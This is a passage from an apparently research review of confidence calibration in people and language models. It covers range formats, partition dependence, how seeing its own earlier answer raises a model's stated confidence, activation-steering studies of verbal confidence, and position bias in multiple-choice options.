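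Merely leaning towards an option may be enough to distort how people interpret later information. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) described a possible business to entrepreneurs, then gave them four more pieces of information, each written and pretested to favour neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs tended to read this neutral information as support for the decision they already preferred, and became more confident in it without good reason. Asking about confidence before the formal choice would not remove this kind of bias. Researchers could test a model similarly by adding neutral facts after it has stated a preference.

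### Probabilities and ranges

Half-range and full-range questions both ask for a probability. Researchers can instead ask for a range, such as the smallest range that a person is 90% sure contains the population of Burma. The same knowledge can look well or badly calibrated depending on the form of the answer, an effect that Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) called format dependence.

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) reproduces a comparison of all three forms by Juslin and Persson (2002). Overconfidence was close to zero with half-range questions, slightly higher with full-range questions, and extreme when people produced their own ranges. In studies of this kind, the ranges that people are 100% sure of often contain only about 40% of the true values.

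The format in which people choose an answer first therefore produced the least overconfidence. Full-range questions produced a little more, which random errors could explain. If a belief of 50% is reported as 40% or 60%, folding turns both reports into 60%, while a scale that starts at 50% turns them into 50% and 60%.

Hansson and colleagues explain the much larger effect of ranges with a naive sampling model. Suppose someone has to judge the population of Burma without knowing it. In this model, they recall a few similar countries, say four others in Asia, and treat these as typical of all such countries.

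When people are asked how likely it is that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million, they count how many of the four countries in their sample fall in that range. If one does, they answer 25%. When they are asked for a range that they are 50% sure contains Burma's population, they use the middle half of the sample. For example, if one of the four countries has 25 million people or fewer and three have 60 million or fewer, they answer "between 25 and 60 million".

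The first method is nearly unbiased, because the proportion of a random sample that falls in a fixed range is right on average. The second gives ranges that are too narrow. A small sample usually misses the extremes, so it is less spread out than the full set, and its centre is usually in the wrong place. If populations followed a normal distribution, a 50% range based on four countries would contain 39% of all the populations when its centre was right, but only 34% on average once errors in the centre are included.

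A short calculation shows how large the effect can be for ranges that people are 100% sure of. Under the model, such a range runs from the smallest recalled country to the largest. With three recalled countries, the target is the fourth, and each of the four is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. The target therefore lies outside the range with probability 2/4. With n recalled countries, the probability that the range contains the target is

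(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This gives 50% for three countries, 60% for four and 75% for seven. In a simulation by Hansson and colleagues, which used population figures for 188 countries, about half of the ranges based on samples of three also contained the target. The judge's only mistake in this model is not allowing for the small sample; the judge has no preference for evidence on one side.

Hansson and colleagues tested the model on 40 students. Half produced ranges for the populations of randomly drawn countries that they were 50%, 75% or 100% sure were correct. Each of the others saw the 120 ranges produced by one of these students and gave the probability that each range was correct. The students who judged ranges were significantly less overconfident than those who produced them. When the judging group later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident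 as the first group.

The model predicts almost no overconfidence among people who judge ranges, but their overconfidence was still about 10 points. The researchers suggest that students in both groups recalled many of the same countries. Someone who recalled the same four countries as the student who wrote "between 25 and 60 million" would find two of them inside the range and agree that 50% was right. *Subjective probability intervals* (2004) reports that in two further experiments, judging ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence.

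Researchers can run the same test on a model by asking for a 90% range and then asking, in a new chat, how likely that range is to contain the answer. The sampling account predicts that the second figure will be below 90% and closer to the actual share of ranges that contain the answer, and that the gap between the two figures will be smaller on subjects where the model can draw on more examples. If the second figure is also 90% when only half of the ranges contain the answer, the model's overconfidence does not come from the form of the reply.

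### Favoured numbers, categories and positions

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, explain that people may write "50" to mean "it's a fifty-fifty chance" without intending a probability of 50%. This leaves a "blip" of extra 50s in the results. When Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) had people think aloud as they answered, people used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty. People who answer 50% are more likely than others to say that they have "no idea" or that nobody can know the chances.

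Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tried to reduce the number of 50% answers. They asked 5,366 Dutch adults for the probability of events such as catching the flu or dying within ten years. Some typed a number, and others clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. The line reduced the share of answers at exactly 50% by 10 percentage points, but it also recorded two decimal places, so a click near the middle seldom counted as 50%. After rounding to whole numbers, the reduction was 4 points. Average probabilities did not differ systematically between the two formats, and answers on the line matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed answers did.

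For someone who has no idea of the answer, "fifty-fifty" is the right estimate when there are two options, but it is 25 points too high with four and can be almost 50 points too high on an open question. If one answer in five were a "fifty-fifty" of this kind, it would add 5 points to overconfidence with four options and up to 10 on open questions. A model that learned the phrase from human text might make the same error. Researchers could check whether a cluster of answers at 50% remains as the number of options changes, since a coherent guess would fall from 50% with two options to 25% with four and 10% with ten.

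People may also perceive the spacing of the scale incorrectly. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), a study of 213 people in Sweden, describes how a stated probability p may feel like a different probability r:

r = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When k is 1, the stated and felt probabilities are equal. When k is 0.5, a stated 80% feels like 67%, so a person who is 67% sure will write 80%. This person's belief could be perfectly calibrated, and the error would come entirely from how they use the scale. The researchers expected people with weaker number skills to have a lower k and to be more overconfident. Overconfidence was related to number skills, as expected, and was zero among the more skilled. A model with the same problem would rank its answers correctly but state numbers that were too extreme, so rescaling them would improve ECE and leave AUROC unchanged.

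Offering people fewer levels of confidence does not seem to reduce overconfidence. Fischhoff and colleagues had 175 people answer 50 two-option questions, sort their answers into three, four, five or six piles by how sure they were, and give each pile a probability. The researchers hoped that sorting would make people think about what they knew before they thought about numbers. Average confidence was 71.6% and accuracy was 59.5%. Overconfidence was about the same as in an earlier group that had used the ordinary scale. With only three piles, about half of the people never used 100%, but the rest were still wrong about 20% of the time when they did. Nearly everyone kept a pile for 50%.

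The list of possible answers can also change the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe partition dependence, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose a person's knowledge supports a probability of 60% for an event, but the equal share still has a weight of one quarter in their answer. If the list contains only the event and "anything else", the answer is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 60% = 57.5%. If the list splits "anything else" into five categories, the equal share falls to 1/6 and the answer to about 49%, even though the event and the evidence are the same.

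The wording of a question can affect people's probability estimates by suggesting a set of possibilities, even if it doesn't list them. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of asking about the weather. One question was how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. The other was how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven. People's answers moved towards 1/2 for the first question and towards 1/7 for the second.

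Partition dependence gives one of the clearest predictions for models, because researchers can split or merge the wrong options without changing the right one. If a model behaves like these participants, splitting the wrong options into more categories will lower its probability for the right option, even though the categories cover the same possibilities as before. The effect should be largest when the model knows little about the question. It could also reduce overconfidence, since with k options the pull towards 1/k lowers any probability above 1/k.

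In a dissertation, Haran developed a way of asking that is meant to reduce overconfidence. The researcher divides the whole range of possible values into intervals, and the respondent gives a probability for each. People are less overconfident with this method than when they produce a single range, and sometimes the overconfidence disappears. Part of the benefit could come from partition dependence, which spreads probability over more intervals. Changing the number of intervals would show how much.

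*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that test takers who guess tend to look for the right answer in the middle of a list, and that test writers tend to put it there. If the right answers are evenly spread over the positions, this guessing habit does not affect accuracy. It affects calibration only if people mistake their preference for knowledge and state more confidence in the middle options. Researchers who move the options around should therefore record both the option a model picks and the confidence it states, since one can change without the other.

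### The dispute over trick questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) and Juslin argued that much of the reported overconfidence came from how psychologists picked their questions. When people do not know an answer, they rely on clues that usually work. Suppose a clue gives the right answer for 80% of all pairs of cities, and people who use it state 80% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated over all pairs, but they will look 20 points overconfident if a researcher picks a set in which the clue works only 60% of the time.

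Drawing questions at random avoids this. Ariely and colleagues reanalysed answers to a random set of 120 questions on six topics, including the latitudes of capital cities, the populations of countries and life expectancy. Juslin had compared this set with questions that other participants had picked.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) replied that the randomly chosen questions were easier, and that easy questions produce less overconfidence. Other researchers then used harder questions and found overconfidence again. In response, Juslin and colleagues reported from their review of 130 groups that difficulty does not fully explain why overconfidence differs between hand-picked and randomly chosen questions.

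They also raise a problem for Koriat and colleagues' explanation. If people are overconfident because they search for evidence in favour of their answer, it is unclear why they become underconfident on easy questions. They would have to start searching for evidence against their answer once accuracy passed about 75%.

Unfair questions cannot fully explain overconfidence, however. The Swedish study used questions designed to be representative, and overconfidence still varied with people's skill with numbers. The choice of questions also cannot explain a difference between two formats that use the same ones. Hansson and colleagues drew their countries at random, and both groups worked with the same ranges, so their result does not depend on trick questions.

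The benefit of listing reasons is less certain. Koriat and colleagues took their questions from a pool made for earlier research, in which as few as 32% of people had answered some questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. People have the most objections to find when their first answers are often wrong, so looking for objections might help less on questions drawn at random.

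Benchmarks for language models can have the same flaw. If their makers select questions that earlier models got wrong, a model may look overconfident on the benchmark even if it is well calibrated on the questions people ordinarily ask. Comparing two formats on the same questions is safer, but a format that helps on hard questions should also be tested on a random set.

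## Whether answering first raises a model's stated confidence

People remember the answers they choose, so a psychologist cannot ask someone to judge a question again as if for the first time. A language model keeps only the text of the conversation from one reply to the next, so researchers can remove any record of its choice by deleting its answer. This lets them test how a recorded choice affects confidence, which the experiments with circled options could not settle.

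### Hiding the model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. In a second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They then gave it advice attributed to a fictional language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced with "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

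On average across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones.

The researchers also measured confidence, using token probabilities rather than stated confidence. They read the probabilities of "a" and "b" just before the model wrote its answer, and rescaled them in the way that best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. A visible first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 21 percentage points, compared with 20 points for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 14 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI did not make probabilities available for its reasoning model o1-preview, but that model also changed its first answer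 less often when that answer was visible (18.1% against 42.6%).

A model that has already written "b" might write "b" again just because text tends to repeat itself. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers and only 8.8% of the answers it had actually given, so it was not simply copying, though it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers. Text in the conversation might also outweigh knowledge from training. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the conversation. The difference remained, at 17.2% against 33.2%.

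The effect of showing the first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. The researchers conclude that the model is biased towards answers it takes to be its own. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reasonable basis for ignoring its answer. A fairer comparison would give the same accuracy for both sources.

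When the advice was blank, the models learned nothing new between the two turns, so their confidence in the original answer should have stayed the same. Gemma 3 12B's confidence did stay the same when the answer was hidden, but it rose by 21 points when the answer was visible. GPT-4o's confidence fell by 15 points when the answer was hidden and rose by 14 when it was visible. About half of GPT-4o's gap between the two conditions is therefore a loss of confidence when the answer was hidden. That loss would be expected if the first choice was partly luck, because the higher of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, and asking again with a slightly different prompt produces new errors. GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers even though the advice was blank.

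Disagreement had the opposite effect to a visible answer. Suppose a model gives its answer 80% and learns that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose the other option. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

which is a fall of 17 points. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes's rule allows, which in this example would take it down to about 37%. Its reaction to agreement was almost exactly right. So the same model can be overconfident or underconfident about the same answer, depending on what else is in the conversation.

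### The same answer in the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured stated confidence as well as token probabilities in six open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They placed an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, as part of the question. Then they asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

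| Confidence measure | Average increase for the model's "own" answer | Average increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Label, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The increase varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The confidence stated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also rose, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures. Deference to users, which is common in chat models, would have made the models more confident in the user's answer, but they were less confident in it.

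For percentages and labels, the prompt's wording changed along with the position of the answer. One version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Changing only that word would show how much it contributes. The percentages are also not quite what a user would see, because the researchers took the number from 0 to 100 with the highest probability after correcting for the model's general preference for some numbers.

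A bigger difficulty is that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this with all four options of every question. Three quarters of the answers the model had supposedly given were therefore wrong, and it would never have chosen many of them. Testing all four options does allow a check on coherence, because the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged 198–315% (50–79% per option) in the assistant's turn and 135–243% (34–61% per option) in the user's turn, although only 25% of the options are right.

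Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore removed only part of the excess. The rest is consistent with the result from the circled options, where singling out an answer seemed to raise people's confidence in it.

### When a past choice is good evidence

Suppose a model gets 70% of four-option questions right. Someone who cannot read the question but knows which option the model picked should give that option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%. The model's choice is therefore evidence, and a model that gives more confidence to its own answers is not necessarily making a mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as the model trusting that it would have given a different answer if it had not been confident in this one.

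In the main experiment, the researchers had written the answers that the record attributed to the model, whereas in ordinary use the model has written them itself. The increases of 16 to 27 points therefore do not measure how much a model's confidence rises when it answers a question and then rates its own answer.

A model's earlier answer is less useful as evidence when the model can also read the question. Suppose a model rereads a two-option question and assigns 75% to the option it chose earlier, and its earlier choices are right 75% of the time. If the two judgments were independent, the odds would be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, and its confidence should rise to 90%. If the second judgment merely repeats the first, errors included, its confidence should stay at 75%. Both judgments come from the same model with the same knowledge, so the right figure is probably closer to 75%.

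The latitude experiment sets a stricter limit on how much a model's earlier answer can justify raising its confidence. Gemma's first-turn confidence already reflected everything that had led to its choice, so learning which option it had chosen could not justify another 21 points. The increase would be justified only if the first figure had been much too low, which is unlikely because the researchers had calibrated it. However, they calibrated it only on first answers, and the same rescaling may not suit probabilities that the model produces when it can see an earlier answer.

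Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran tests without listed options, using school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. They describe the answers as self-generated, so these tests are a better guide to ordinary use. Averaged over the six models, confidence was 8 to 20 points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's, depending on the test and the measure. An answer is equally likely to be right in either turn, and average ECE was lower when it appeared in the user's turn. Models therefore seem to give too much weight to the record that they chose an answer, even when that record is true.

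### Asking for confidence without an answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested their method, answer-free confidence estimation, which asks for confidence and answers in separate prompts. One prompt shows a model ten questions and asks how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10, and the other collects the answers. They used nine sets of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high school, college and expert level.

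For comparison, they also used the usual choice-then-confidence format, in which the model gives an answer together with its confidence in it. In a third version, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. The table gives the average ECE over the nine sets, in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence in each answer | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answers |
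|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

(These averages come from the paper's scores for each set. The averages it prints for GPT-4o and Claude 3 seem to have been swapped.)

With this method, the model gives no answers and rates ten questions together. The middle column separates the effects of these two changes. Rating questions together accounted for about half of the improvement for GPT-4o and very little of it for Llama, and it made Claude's calibration worse. For Llama and Claude, most of the improvement came when the models stopped giving answers. An estimate of seven out of ten also gives every question in the group the same 70%, so a user cannot use it to decide which answers to check.

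Even this comparison is imperfect, because the wording also changes from how many questions the model answered correctly to how many it can answer correctly, which turns a review into a forecast. The number of questions in each prompt also matters. On college chemistry, GPT-4o's average confidence after answering was 82% with ten questions and 96% with five, while its average confidence without answering was 78% in both cases.

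Answering first raises stated confidence mostly on hard questions. On the three expert sets, GPT-4o's average confidence was 73% when it answered ten questions first and 61% when it did not answer. Its accuracy was 46% and 48%. On the six easier sets, its average confidence was 91% and 90%. If answering added a fixed amount to confidence, the easier sets should have shown a larger difference.

On some easy sets, the method made calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right, but its ECE rose from 1.4 points in the usual format to 17.1 without answers. Claude's rose from 4.2 to 17.1 on the same subject. Xu and colleagues say the method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. They also found that the two models' confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so the method may mainly have lowered a confidence level that was high for all questions. Always stating 55% for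 Claude's answers would have given an average ECE of 15.3 points, almost as good as the 13.8 in the table. Much of the improvement therefore depends on how many hard questions the test contains.

A small test with 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, had a similar result. When GPT-4o answered and rated each answer, its confidence averaged 87% and its accuracy was 31%. Without answers, its confidence averaged 25% and its accuracy was 36%, so a very overconfident model had become underconfident by 11 points. (The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free method here, which cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.)

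Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes over the model's processing and leaves it with a standard level of confidence, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that, before working out an answer, a model can judge only how hard the questions look, so it estimates its general ability rather than the quality of a particular answer. Lower confidence on difficult physics questions may then be a sensible response to having less information.

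### When a model computes its confidence

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what answering changes. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this to find out when stated confidence arises. A model might assess its answer only when a prompt asks for confidence, or it might do so as soon as the answer ends and retrieve the assessment later. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose a confidence label. Because the instructions come after the line break, they cannot affect the activations there.

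The researchers calculated the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model was running, a technique called steering. Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the confidence label also changed it, but in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

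They also copied the activations at the line break for a low-confidence answer into the same place for a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had much less effect, so the activations at the line break carry information about confidence, not only about the answer's content.

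In another test, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of replies, no more than a control did. With a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from drawing directly on the line break changed about 21% of replies. Doing the same with the longer prompt had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the many tokens in between. The results are consistent with the idea that the model assesses its answer right after giving it and retrieves that assessment later, though the researchers allow that other routes may contribute.

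Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers describe the model's assessment as a richer evaluation of the answer than token probabilities provide. But stated confidence was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

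This work suggests why removing the answer can matter so much. If a model usually bases its stated confidence on an assessment that forms when an answer ends, it has to use something else when the prompt contains no answer. The work does not show that choosing an answer inflates the assessment. The researchers put the answer into the prompt as text, and they point out that this produces the same activations as if the model had just written it. The activations would also be the same if somebody else had written that answer.

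### Confidence as a readiness to commit

Stated confidence might also measure something other than the chance of being right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their confidence, measured earlier without that option, fell below a certain level. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even when the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence, although it was worse than token-probability confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

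They also found that Gemma 3 27B abstained less when steered towards higher confidence and more when steered towards lower confidence. But they built the steering direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where it did not, so the direction may have represented a tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence better predicts a model's decision to commit to an answer or the answer's correctness. The model first answered a question. A separate prompt showed it the answer as "your previous answer" and asked for one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another prompt asked the model either to commit to the answer, which would then go to a user, or to abstain. The confidence prompt did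 not mention this decision.

Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence labels, one for separating correct answers from incorrect ones and one for separating answers that the model commits to from those it withholds. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

For four models without step-by-step reasoning, tested on two sets of questions, the gap in stated confidence was between 0.05 and 0.26. The gap in token-probability confidence was between −0.06 and 0.14, and close to zero on average. For four reasoning models tested on four sets of questions, the gap in stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and question set.

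A positive gap does not show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. In the earlier example, the model stated 80% confidence in five answers and 40% in the other five. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71. If the model commits to every answer above 50% and withholds the rest, its confidence predicts that decision with an AUROC of 1, so the gap is 0.29. The gap appears because confidence fully determines the decision, while answers with the same confidence can be right or wrong.

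Kumaran recognised this threshold account as the main rival explanation and tried to rule it out. He used token-probability confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about correctness, because it was the best predictor of correctness in the models without reasoning. He then predicted each stated confidence from it with a linear regression and kept only the residual, which is the stated confidence minus the prediction. If the regression predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 85%, the residual is 15 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy measure of the evidence, the residual would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the decision.

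It still predicted the decision, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77 across the eight combinations of model and question set. Its AUROCs for predicting correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, with a median of 0.49, which is no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a separate readiness to commit, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

This conclusion depends on where the noise enters. If it enters only when the model writes a label, the residual should predict nothing, so the residual analysis does rule out that kind of noise. But suppose a familiar name in the question makes the model overestimate its chance of being right. If the label and the decision both rely on that estimate, both will shift, while the answer is no more likely to be correct. The residual will then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, so the analysis doesn't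 rule out that the label is a mistaken estimate of correctness.

Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 31B just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about committing. A simple classifier trained on these activations had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit, but only 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. For activations at the end of the question, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran takes the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 as a sign that the readiness to commit emerges largely after the model has answered. But the earlier activations came before the model had read the answer options, so reading the options could explain some of the rise.

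For the steering test, he built one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token-probability confidence. He then removed from the first direction everything it shared with the second. Steering Gemma 4 along the remaining direction towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. He did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate.

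The steering result is good evidence that the activations behind stated confidence influence what Gemma 4 does next, and that token probabilities do not fully explain it. The result does not show whether those activations reflect a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, since either could drive the decision. The AUROC gap also cannot show whether stated confidence is too high, because AUROC does not depend on the average level of confidence.

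### What a test of choosing would need

A language model's choice of answer can affect its later judgment only through the text the choice leaves in the conversation, whereas a person's choice might change what they remember or how they feel about an answer even if nobody writes it down. The text singles out one answer and records that the model gave it.

The latitude experiment removes both the answer and the record when it hides the answer, so it measures their combined effect. The version with another model's answer is meant to isolate the record, but it also changes what the prompt says about accuracy. Moving an answer between turns comes closest to isolating the record, because the answer stays in view. However, the wording also changes, and most of the records in the main experiment are false. Answer-free estimation removes the answer, which is what the confidence is about. In the commitment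 experiments, the answer is present throughout, so there is no comparison with a model that has not answered.

A cleaner test would ask the model for the probability of every option before it chooses one, then ask again about the chosen option in two separate copies of the conversation. The answer would appear in the assistant's turn in one copy and in the user's turn in the other, with the same wording and the same information about how often its source is right. A rise in both copies would come from singling out the answer, and any further rise when the answer is in the assistant's turn would come from the record that the model chose it. Accuracy on a random set of questions would show how much of either rise was justified.

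Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on stated confidence comes from the questions without listed options, where models were 8 to 20 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. This supports the first step of the claim, that the format distorts the confidence models report, but only for the effect of labeling an answer as the model's. The experiments with people would have suggested a different result, since people were less overconfident after choosing in three of the four.

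## How the order and number of answer options affect confidence

Many of the questions that researchers use to test confidence come with a list of options. The first option is usually labelled A, so a model that picks A too often may be favouring either the first position or the letter. Both count as position bias, and telling them apart requires two different changes to the prompt.

Suppose a question lists a liqueur, a stone, an island and a dance as A, B, C and D. Reordering the four words under fixed letters shows whether the model favours a slot, but not whether it favours the slot's position or its letter. If the model picks the first slot too often, a researcher can separate the two by keeping the words in place and relabelling the lines C, A, D and B. The excess picks will move to the second line if the model was following the letter A, or stay on the first line if it was following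 the position. Removing the letters altogether leaves position as the only possible source of the slot preference.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models that are now old. Moving every correct answer on MMLU to A raised the accuracy of Llama 30B from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving every correct answer to D lowered it to 41.2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they calculated how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of this model's bias seems to have come from the letters. Some other models, including Llama 30B, still had a pronounced bias without letters. The comparison is also imperfect, because without letters a model has to reproduce or rate the whole text of an option instead of naming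 a letter.

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) calculates how far accuracy could swing if someone who knew the answers picked the best or the worst order for each question. The swing was 13 to 53 points for GPT-4, depending on the subject, and 43 to 74 points for the older InstructGPT. These figures exaggerate position bias because they include every question the model gets right in one order and wrong in another, whatever the reason. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a model that guessed at random each time would almost always be right in at least one order and wrong in another. Its swing would be close to 100 points even though it favoured no position.

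### The effect in newer models

The order of the answer options now makes very little difference on questions that the leading models nearly always get right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy was 98.8% in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and only five questions changed between right and wrong. Across leading models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of questions changed, compared with 25–30% for small models.

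After the options were shuffled, the small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost. A model with a strong preference for A would do the same if the correct answers were spread evenly over the slots both before and after shuffling, so this result does not justify the paper's conclusion that the small models were responding at random and not to position. To detect a position preference, researchers have to put all the correct answers in one slot and repeat the test for each slot.

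Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested models on questions from Chilean teacher exams and found that some did worse when the correct answer was D. They note that their design cannot show whether these models were avoiding the letter or the last position. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, moved the correct answers on MMLU to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and the model's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

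Position bias is easier to find when a question has no obvious answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models chose between policies listed in random order, so a model that ignored order would pick each position equally often. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option in 61.8% of 6,704 answers, Claude in 54.7% and Gemini in 49.9%. On another two-option set, all three chose the second option close to 50% of the time. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tamba, who tried every order of the options with four models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

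*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) explains much of this pattern. The study tested 41 open models on questions from 12 benchmarks, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every slot. The flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations, fell steeply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). The chosen option changed mostly when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, even on questions that the model got wrong in every rotation.

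A model with a low flip rate can still prefer a particular slot. Ok and colleagues prove that, under such rotations, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the questions that flip. A model that flips on 40% of questions, with an unevenness of 5 points among those questions, has an overall unevenness of 2 points. So does a model that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 20 points. The second model favours certain letters much more strongly when it is unsure, which matters for its confidence on those questions.

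### How order changes the confidence in an answer

Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as the product of two numbers, the model's preference m for that letter's slot and its evidence e for the option placed there:

P(letter i) = mᵢ × e(option at i) / (sum of the same product over all letters)

Suppose a model's evidence gives options W, X, Y and Z probabilities of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, but the model also gives slot A twice the weight of each other slot. With W in slot A, multiplying each probability by its slot's weight gives 0.80, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. These add up to 1.40, so W gets 0.80/1.40, or 57%. The table shows all four rotations.

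| Options in slots A to D | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 57% | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Z, W, X, Y | 36% | 32% | 14% | 18% |
| Y, Z, W, X | 35% | 30% | 26% | 9% |
| X, Y, Z, W | 30% | 52% | 11% | 7% |
| Average | 39% | 35% | 15% | 10% |

With the same evidence each time, the model answers W in three of the orders, with 57%, 36% and 35% confidence, and X in the fourth, with 52% confidence.

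A preference for a slot also produces overconfidence. If the evidence is calibrated, W is right 40% of the time and X 35%, so accuracy over the four orders averages about 39%. Confidence in the chosen answer averages 45%, which is 6 points too high, because the model tends to choose the option whose probability the favoured slot has raised. If the evidence for W were 97% and the rest were divided equally, the same preference would move W's probability only between 96% and 98.5%, which is why a very accurate model can seem unaffected.

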